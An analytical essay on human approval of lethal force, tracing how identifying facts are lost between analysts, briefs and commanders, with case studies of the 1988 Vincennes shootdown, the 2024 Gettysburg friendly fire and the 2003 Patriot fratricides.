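# Human authorisation of lethal force when information is lost along the chain of command

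## How approval works, and what a lost fact does to it

Human authorisation of lethal force means requiring a person's approval before an attack, or giving a person the power to stop one. Armed forces apply it to air strikes, artillery, air defence and armed drones. Officials also cite it as a safeguard when software helps find and choose targets.

The authoriser, meaning the person whose approval the rules require, often never sees the target. Information reaches the authoriser through a series of relays, the people and systems that receive information and pass on a version of it. Each step from one relay to the next is a handover. The most important facts are identifying information, meaning anything that bears on whether a target is military, civilian or friendly. When a strike hits the wrong people, it helps to ask which fact would have identified the target correctly, who held it, where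 in the chain it was lost or changed, and what the authoriser heard and could have checked.

### From sensor to weapon

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual of targeting doctrine for the US armed forces, divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, the choice of weapon, the commander's decision, the attack, and an assessment of the result. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) uses the same phases to structure a ten-day course for American and allied staff.

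In a hypothetical case, a drone's camera records trucks entering a walled compound every night. The compound might be an ammunition depot or a bakery.

An analyst who thinks a building is a depot nominates it as a potential target and opens a target record, the entry or folder that records what a target is and why forces may attack it. The American version is the electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal material on one site or person. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* described the folder as the evidence that a building is, for example, a weapons cache and not a general store. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, reported that the Pentagon's standards for this work warn in bold type of strategic damage when diligence fails.

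The analyst describes the compound's physical characteristics (location, size, construction) and its functional ones, meaning what it is used for. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that functional characteristics are often hard to discern and that analysts have to infer them from known facts. The functional description is the weakest part of the record, because an overhead photograph can show where the walls are but not what the trucks carry.

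Two checks can follow. In target vetting, the national intelligence agencies test whether the intelligence behind the record is accurate. Vetting is optional in the 2018 doctrine. A commander can ask for it where a target is at high risk of being mischaracterised or may serve both civilian and military purposes, but the doctrine advises against vetting everything, since that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but it requires somebody to notice the risk before anyone checks for it. If a bakery is recorded as a depot with no sign of doubt, the record gives the commander no reason to ask for vetting. Even when the agencies do vet a target, the commander keeps the authority to strike whatever they reply.

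Validation, the other check, determines whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. It relies on the record's description of the target, so a target recorded as an ammunition depot will pass.

Staff also have to compare the target with the no-strike list, a register of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, that forces must not attack. The contents page of the American instruction on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), shows separate steps for identifying a site, nominating it, verifying the entry, approving it, distributing the list and changing a site's status. A clinic that opened last month may be held up at any of these steps. Germany pointed out in a note to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), that a site can be listed for policy reasons alone, so not every attack on a listed site breaks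 the law. More important here, a site's absence from the list proves little, because the law protects a civilian bakery whether or not anyone has listed it.

A legal adviser then considers the proposal, and specialists estimate the collateral damage, which is the harm to people and property other than the target. Both rely on the record to say what the target is. If the record wrongly lists a bakery as an ammunition depot, the lawyer can be right that the depot may be attacked and still approve the destruction of a bakery. The specialists estimate the harm to the houses next door, but they assume the compound itself has been identified correctly.

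The proposal is much shorter by the time it reaches the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe target folders as extensive and detailed, and tell targeting staff to condense each one into a brief. Planners use such material to build a recommended plan. The commander of the air, land or sea component approves the plan, and the overall commander normally hears a summary of it. The decision is whether to approve, reject or modify a prioritised list of targets. Condensing is necessary because nobody could run a campaign by reading every folder in full. In the longest exercise on the Joint Targeting School's course, which lasts seven hours, students produce a brief for the commander's approval. But each summary is also a handover, in which the writer decides which doubts to include.

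Orders then go to the unit that will carry out the attack. Before attacking, the weapon's crew needs positive identification, which is the degree of certainty about a target's identity that the rules of engagement require. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it comes from observing the target's characteristics by eye, by electronic and radar methods, or by identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off, and an airliner carries no secret military code.

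These methods mostly establish physical facts. A pilot can confirm beyond doubt that the building in the sight is the one in the target folder without knowing that the folder is wrong about what happens inside.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The number of these steps a target passes through depends mainly on how much time there is. In deliberate targeting, staff plan the attack in advance, sometimes days ahead and sometimes years. The large regional headquarters of the US armed forces keep databases and folders of targets for wars that may never happen, and a commander who does go to war starts from those files. Deliberate targeting leaves time for vetting, legal review and a search of the no-strike list, but circumstances can also change in that time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask that the intelligence agencies get a chance to restate their concerns before the commander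 decides, especially if the target was validated long before. This is sensible, but it depends on an agency having checked the target again.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. Decisions can take minutes or hours. The doctrine breaks the work into six steps. Sensors detect something (find), establish its identity and exact location (fix) and follow it (track). Staff then choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain a decision (target), the unit attacks (engage), and someone looks at the result (assess). In dynamic targeting, the operator is often near the start of the chain as well as at its end. A drone crew describes a scene to a headquarters, and a commander and a legal adviser judge it largely from that description.

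The same general standards of diligence apply to both kinds of targeting, though the doctrine allows a dynamic target to be attacked with less detail on file, provided the intelligence satisfies the operational and legal requirements. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete most of the steps itself, after much shorter coordination and approval. Having fewer handovers reduces the chances of losing a fact, but it also means fewer people are involved who might know that the compound is a bakery.

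Allies do not entirely agree on when positive identification must happen. In its note to the NATO doctrine, Italy holds that only dynamic targeting always requires it during the execution phase. On that reading, a planned strike could rely on an identification made much earlier, so the age of the record itself becomes a safety concern.

### In the loop and on the loop

A design has a human in the loop if force follows only after a person approves that particular engagement. One example is American policy in 2021 on shooting down small drones. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who told reporters at the time that his side had no authority to have a human out of the loop.

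With a human on the loop, the system engages targets by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry to defend against incoming missiles, works this way. In automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires without a further command, but the crew can order it to hold fire.

If the person does nothing, an in-the-loop weapon holds fire, while an on-the-loop weapon fires. A missing fact therefore leads to a wrongful attack by an in-the-loop weapon only if the remaining information misleads the authoriser into approving it. With an on-the-loop weapon, a wrongful attack can go ahead simply because nothing alarming reaches the supervisor in time.

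The argument for accepting that risk is speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded the air defence of North America, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, so that machines could do what they do well and decisions could keep up with events. It is hard to see what else would work against a missile seconds away, but the argument is much weaker when the target is a building that has been listed in a database for years.

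DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should drop the loop vocabulary. He argues that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. He also objects that the phrase sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement and draws attention away from what people did further upstream. I think this second objection holds however one draws the loop, because a person who gives approval based on a wrong file is still in it.

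Software makes the upstream part larger. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare two technologies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets once someone has activated it, and is used only to execute a mission. A decision-support system sorts data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides, and armed forces can also use it in earlier phases, such as drawing up target lists. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies something can attack it at once, whereas a misidentification by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person acts on it. This may make decision-support systems safer, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person can slide into passive approval through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

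### Four ways a fact fails

An identifying fact can fail to protect a target in four ways, and they call for different repairs.

A fact that matters to the approval may never be recorded. For example, a camera above a compound shows trucks but not the flour inside them, and nobody asks the people who live nearby what the trucks carry. Better communication would not help, because nobody in the chain of command can pass on a fact that nobody has collected.

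A fact can also be lost because it is recorded where people in the chain of command do not look. The town's business register may list a bakery at the target's address, or an analyst in another office may have written a note saying so, but the people who build the target folder work from a different database. The no-strike list is meant to prevent this for the most sensitive sites, but it works only if the entry is current and someone checks the target folder against it. The remedy is to link the records or to require the people who build the folder to search beyond their own.

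A fact can also enter the right record and then change as it is passed on. "Probably a depot, though the night traffic would also fit a bakery" becomes "probable depot" in the brief and "depot" on the list. Nobody has lied, but each writer has shortened the text and kept what seemed to be the point. If one relay leaves out a caveat, anyone who reads only that relay's version will miss it. It helps to give the authoriser a way to see the original words, or to use a format that requires each writer to include any doubts.

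Last, the commander may receive the fact intact but not believe it. Told that the site could be a bakery, the commander sets the warning aside, perhaps because other reports contradict it or because earlier warnings like it proved false. The American doctrine allows this, since a doubtful answer from the vetting agencies does not remove the commander's authority to strike. More information of the same sort may not help. A remedy has to change how much weight a warning carries, for instance by requiring the authoriser to resolve it before going ahead.

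Real cases often mix these. A vague record makes a careless summary more likely, and people who have received many false alarms through the chain learn to discount a true one.

### What a later reader cannot recover

Adding another approver is a common response to a mistaken strike. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, shows when that can help.

Let X be the truth about a site, civilian or military. Let Y be the analyst's file and Z the brief that someone writes from the file. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much the file reduces uncertainty about the truth, on average:

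I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the site before anyone reads the file, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both come in bits; one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The data processing inequality then states that if Z is produced from Y alone,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, a brief written only from the file cannot contain more information about the site than the file does. The proof is short. The information that Y and Z carry together can be split in two ways:

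I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is what the brief adds for someone who already has the file, which is zero because the brief comes from the file alone. The term I(X;Y|Z) is what the file would still add for someone who has read the brief, and it cannot be negative. So I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z), and this second term is the information lost in the handover.

The same step applies to a summary of the brief, and to a summary of that summary. If an earlier relay dropped a fact, no later reader can recover it from the message, however senior or clever they are.

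The word "alone" matters because the inequality does not limit information from outside the file, such as what a legal adviser who grew up in the town remembers about the smell of bread. It also allows for a perfect handover, in which the two sides are equal because the brief keeps everything that bears on X. The inequality limits what a message contains but not how well people use it, and a commander with four minutes may decide better from one good page than from a folder of two hundred. That is the argument for summaries, but nobody downstream can tell from the page what it left out.

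### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Staff propose 1,000 targets, of which 20 are civilian. An analyst examines them all and marks 18 of the 20 (90%) as civilian, and marks no others. The file then passes through three handovers, and each mark has a 0.8 probability of surviving each one. The commander spares every site that is still marked when the file arrives and approves the rest.

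The share of civilian sites that reach the commander marked is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.46, or about 46%.

| Point in the chain | Civilian sites with a mark | Civilian sites without one | Chance that an unmarked target is civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's file | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| After one handover | 14.4 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| After two handovers | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.9% |
| After three, at the commander's desk | 9.2 | 10.8 | 1.1% |

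About 9 civilian sites are spared and 11 are struck. The analyst missed only 2 of those 11. The marks on the other 9 were lost in the handovers, even though each handover preserved four in five of the marks that reached it.

In terms of the inequality, the uncertainty about any one target starts at 0.141 bits. The analyst's marks remove 0.121 bits of it. What remains of those marks when they reach the commander removes 0.056 bits, less than half as much.

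Suppose the armed force adds a second approver, who reads the same file as the commander. This saves none of the 11, because in the file those sites look exactly like genuine military targets. An approver who orders fresh imagery, and recognises 60% of the remaining civilian sites from it, leaves about 4. One who checks the analyst's original file, which takes only a telephone call, leaves 2. The figure of 4 is a little low, because it assumes that new images work as well on the sites the analyst misidentified as on the others, and a site that looks like a depot from the air may still look like one in the new images.

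Improving the analyst would help little. With a perfect analyst and the same handovers, about 10 civilian sites would reach the commander still marked, one more than before. If each handover instead kept 95% of the marks, about 15 would.

Actual chains of command are less regular than this. Losses cluster, because a staff officer who drops one caveat tends to drop others like it, and a mark in a compulsory database field survives better than a remark in free text. Analysts also raise false alarms, which lead the force to pass up legitimate targets and commanders to distrust marks. Even with these complications, adding a second reader of the same file does not recover a fact that is missing from it.

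The commander may also underestimate the risk. Before any screening, the chance that a proposed target was civilian was 2%. For a target that arrives without a mark, it is 10.8 in 990.8, or about 1.1%. But a commander who assumes that marks always survive the handovers will consider only the analyst's errors. The analyst misses 2 civilian sites and leaves 982 targets unmarked, so this commander will put the risk at 2 in 982, or about 0.2%. The true risk is more than five times as high. Over the 991 approvals, the commander will hit about 11 civilian sites instead of the expected 2.

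The commander cannot detect the mistake from their copy of the target list alone. They see 9 marked sites, spare them, and have some reason to think the screening works. An intact chain would also have delivered 9 marks if only 10 of the 1,000 targets had been civilian. To find out whether marks were lost, somebody has to compare the commander's copy with the analyst's or inspect what the bombs hit.

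## Two Aegis cruisers: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and a US Navy fighter in 2024

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers and missiles. The computers had recorded their measurements second by second, so the US Navy could compare the original data with what the commander heard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team did this using the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and answering with the transponder code that the control tower had given it, but the captain, Will Rogers III, heard that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

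### Seven minutes

When Iran Air Flight 655 took off, Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian patrol boats near the Strait of Hormuz. Rear Admiral Less, the American commander in the Gulf, had approved the gunfire. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he did not know that Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters.

The airliner, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, left Bandar Abbas at 06:47 UTC, 27 minutes late. Iran's air force used the same airfield and had moved at least one F-14 there in late June. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. A standing order told ships to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 received that label before anyone had tried to identify it. The identification supervisor, who ran the transponder queries, checked an airline schedule at his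 console, but the flight had been scheduled to leave at 06:20.

All aircraft can answer identification queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and Airbus, which built the plane, had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II. At 06:50 the identification supervisor nevertheless announced a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

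Fogarty attributes this to how the supervisor's set worked. It received replies from a chosen distance and bearing, and this window did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway, then left the setting alone for almost 90 seconds, so the set was still set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas after the airliner had gone. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground could have supplied the reply. Nobody traced that aircraft, so this explanation is probable but unproven. But the ship's main system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

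The table sets the recorded data beside what people said, with distances in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded data | What operators said | What Rogers heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 6,160 ft at 34 miles, Mode III only | Mode II reply, possible F-14 | An F-14 is closing and ignoring warnings |
| 06:51 | 7,000 ft at 29 miles | "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 ft, in a radio warning | The F-14 report, and one call of "possible" commercial aircraft |
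| 06:52 | About 10,000 ft at 20 miles | "Iranian F-14" in one warning, 10,000 ft in another | The F-14 is at 20 miles; he holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 ft at 16 miles, then 12,000 ft at 14 | Altitude falling, from about 15 miles inwards | The F-14 is descending and speeding up |
| 06:54 | 12,370 ft at 12 miles | Altitude still falling | The same; he turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |

Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key. It was at 13,500 feet and still climbing, inside its assigned air corridor.

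The ship taped its radio warnings, in which operators gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Each figure matched the computer's. A minute or so later, their colleagues reported a descent over an internal voice circuit, net 15, which is not on the list of circuits the ship recorded. The investigators therefore had only testimony for the exact words and timing of those reports, and the senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about the timing. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that Rogers heard of a rapid descent during the last minute and forty seconds. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

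### What the captain could have checked

The airliner's steady climb was the fact most likely to have saved it. Fogarty regarded altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. The computers held the altitude, and anyone who selected the aircraft on a console could see it. The transponder code would have been weaker evidence, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civil air routes.

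The altitude information changed between the console and the captain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on aircraft tracks, said on net 15 that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's air-warfare adviser, seated beside him, passed this on. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators faulted a Commander Lustig for not verifying what he told the captain. Crist wrote that a glance at the readout in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser testified that he trusted the men who reported to him and "had no reason to doubt them".

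Rogers also had access to a readout, but he normally left it to operators who, he said, were better trained to read it. His own display was set to follow the boats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. He had less than five minutes to decide after first hearing of the aircraft. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, but they could show a label typed by an operator, and at 06:50 an operator had typed "F-14".

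Rogers did receive one correct warning. At about 06:51 an officer who had noticed the aircraft's slow climb jumped up and told him and his adviser that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning but gave it too little weight, though a bare "possible" was easy to set aside against a named type of fighter and a matching military code.

On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, an operator read the aircraft's Mode III code and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and judged it to be a regular Iranian passenger flight. He and a colleague remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship and turned his attention elsewhere. The investigators' timeline contains no message from Sides to Rogers about a passenger flight, although Sides had just come under his tactical control.

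Less had also agreed to the attack, on condition that Vincennes warned the aircraft first. His flagship had no usable live data link, so he relied on the cruiser's description of an inbound F-14, and his approval rested on the same identification as the captain's.

The official record contains conflicting views on whether accurate altitude information would have stopped Rogers from firing. Crowe thought it unlikely. The aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship and had not answered any warning, and even at 13,000 feet it was low enough to attack within the next nine miles. The orders in force also warned that a suicide attacker would probably look normal until the last moment. Crist, however, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the computer's data.

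Rogers's conduct a minute earlier supports Crist and Fogarty. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but did not, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might give off. He might well have waited longer if he had known that a second sign of hostility was missing.

### Why the altitude came out wrong

The investigators found no fault in the radar or the computers, so they asked for help from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Their analysis gave Fogarty the idea of scenario fulfilment, in which a person already convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit.

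Some direct evidence supports this. After the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, yet he went on reporting it as an F-14. He also testified that he broke in on the circuit at every chance because he feared the officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats. The recorded button presses suggest strain elsewhere in the room. The officer who controlled the missiles pressed "engage" four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. But he was new to the post and had only on-the-job training, so inexperience would explain the error just as well as stress.

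Scenario fulfilment therefore appears in the official record only as an opinion. Fogarty wrote only that unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Crist called it the most reasonable explanation. Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling mistake of the day and said the investigation had not reconciled it with the data.

Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility that later discussion tends to neglect. The coordinator may have called out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have swapped the two figures when he read his screen. The reported descent, which Crist recorded as 1,000 feet per mile, fits this explanation closely. If someone mistakes the distance in miles for the altitude in thousands of feet, an approaching aircraft will seem to lose exactly 1,000 feet with every mile. The coordinator himself remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it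 was 10 miles away. This is not proof, since people also use round figures like 1,000 feet per mile when they estimate. Even if the figures were confused, expectation could explain why nobody questioned a descent by an aircraft they already took for a fighter.

Some of the evidence that operators perceived a descent before the launch probably comes from memories of the crash. Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, and the ship's message to its superiors that day also described the aircraft as descending at that altitude. The airliner passed through roughly that height as it fell, half a minute after the missiles struck. Fogarty made this point about one air controller's recollection, and it probably applies to others.

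According to the official record, the ship's large screens showed no altitude, while the consoles showed current altitude, speed, course and distance. The investigators' list of what a console displayed includes no rate of climb, so an operator had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with the next. Critics of the ship's design have said that the displays gave an altitude but not its trend, which fits the consoles but not the large screens. Crowe recommended that the Navy look at putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which would have let Rogers see the trend without anyone having to report it. The lack of a trend display does not explain why the coordinator reported a descent, though, since two successive readings on his own console would have shown a climb.

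A third explanation comes mainly from later reconstructions. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. When Sides shared the same aircraft as 4131, the computers detected the duplicate, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. On this account, somebody on Vincennes called up 4474 and read out the strike aircraft's figures instead of the airliner's.

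The tapes show that the track number was reused and that an operator once looked up the wrong aircraft. At 06:52 the operator selected 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was doing about 360. Two members of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's own report gave 445, so the possibility that the crew confused the two aircraft should be taken seriously. However, the coordinator remembered that the airliner's number had changed while it was still more than 30 miles away, and the friendly aircraft was above 11,000 feet when the operator selected it, far from 7,800.

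In the official investigation, Fogarty rejected the track-number explanation because he concluded that no crossover had occurred. He had found that no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at the same time. This does not rule out that someone asked for 4474 by mistake. The tapes cannot show whether anyone did, because the system did not preserve what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer selected on their displays.

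### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a recent work on military AI, uses Flight 655 to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. It states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

The 1988 investigation does not support this. Crowe stated that no one had ever claimed that Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The U.S. Department of Defense established that the measurements of altitude, speed, position and Mode III code were correct. The investigators concluded from these that the aircraft had been on a normal commercial flight, but they did so afterwards, with time to study the tapes. During the engagement, people labelled the aircraft in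 the system first as "unknown assumed enemy" and then as an F-14, following orders or a mistaken reading.

The Vincennes crew had a column of numbers that somebody had to read, interpret and pass on. If they had seen the word "airliner" and ignored it, the remedy would have been to teach them to trust the machine more. Experiments on people who reject correct machine advice are useful, but Vincennes is a poor example of the behaviour they measure.

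### Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, launched two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to its own carrier, Harry S. Truman, in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation in detail.

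The aircrews knew that their aircraft belonged to the strike group and were returning to it. Two systems should have passed this information to the cruiser automatically, but both had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network that connects ships and fighters, had regular outages and was down that evening from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The IFF system had broken down repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also reports limits in the ship's radar and problems with the radar of the E-2D surveillance aircraft.

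The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

An invented example shows the danger. Suppose a track has a 10% chance of being hostile. When the ship's IFF equipment works, a friendly jet fails to answer one query in 50, and a hostile missile never answers. Silence then multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by 50, raising the chance to about 85%. If the equipment has failed, the ship gets no reply from friend or enemy, so the chance stays at 10%. Operators who do not know about the fault will put the chance at 85% when it is still 10%.

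Some messages from returning aircraft also went unacknowledged, watchstanders believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and operators tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew took at least one for an anti-ship cruise missile. The information available to the commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, therefore showed no friendly jets still in the air. Air Force Times does not make clear whether he personally knew that the IFF was faulty. He did have a way to ask about aircraft, because he had called his superiors earlier that evening to question the reassignment of strike jets to air defence.

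The investigators concluded that Hodges had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. Fogarty had applied a similar test to Rogers and found that he acted prudently. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, though *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Navy officials described this as a scheduled change of command.

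### What had changed since 1988

On Vincennes, the spoken reports were wrong but the instruments were right, so checking a console would have helped. The Navy had better means of recognising its own aircraft, but the crew of Gettysburg trusted unreliable instruments, and checking them without knowing this could make a crew more confident in the mistake. Fogarty's proposal to show altitude on the large screens would not have revealed that the IFF had failed.

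Both cruisers had gaps in their training. Vincennes left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two preparatory exercises, although Fogarty judged its training adequate. Gettysburg and Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser, which served as the group's air defence command, had rejoined only three days before the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed the shootdown on a lack of integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where subordinates did not press their doubts hard enough.

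The people under fire could also speak to the Navy directly. Fogarty thought that the pilot of Flight 655 was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. In 2024 someone said over a Navy circuit, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

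## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003: supervision of an automated system

On Vincennes, people had to judge from altitude, speed and transponder codes what kind of aircraft was approaching. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has software that makes this judgement and shows the crew the result as a symbol. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, after crews reported incoming enemy missiles. All three airmen aboard the jets died.

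### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to engage. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the firing sequence in *Patriot Wars* (2017). *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) explains how the software recognises a hostile missile.

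| Step | What the system does | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar finds an object and starts a track | Watch the track |
| IFF query | The interrogator sends a query and waits for a coded reply | Load the current codes beforehand |
| Classification | The software compares the flight profile, and any missing IFF reply, with stored criteria | Compare the result with information from outside the battery |
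| Display | A symbol shows the type of target | Apply the rules of engagement and consult headquarters |
| Firing, semi-automatic mode | The system waits for a person | Authorise the launch, or do nothing |
| Firing, automatic mode | The system fires by itself if a launcher is ready | Halt the engagement, or keep the launchers on standby |
| Interceptor in flight | The missile manoeuvres to the target | Abort it |

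The software treats a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the missile symbol already takes the missing reply into account. A crew that sees the symbol and then notes that the track has not answered IFF may think it has two separate reasons to fire.

In semi-automatic mode, a human is "in the loop" and must authorise each engagement, whereas in automatic mode a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. According to Hawley, automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and a mistaken identification is more likely.

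When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but nobody was hurt, and the Army came away confident in the automatic mode.

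### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a track marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. There was no IFF reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

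The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the Army should have set much tighter criteria, based on the threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground check of Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. The air forces had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew the transponder had failed.

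The battery could query Mode 4, but its crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it may have mattered less than the board supposed, because a power failure could well have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from other units, not that the machine was firing by itself. The board thought that with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

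However, the missing equipment would have helped only if the battalion headquarters itself had known about the Tornado. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft lacked the links and common tracking needed to share a picture of the sky.

The aircraft could have been identified because it was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which coordinated the airspace, was the most likely place to find that information, but the people who wrote the procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The crew at the console had only a symbol on the screen and no reply to their identification signal. They could have called through the neighbouring battery or waited. The board concluded that if they had waited,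 the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

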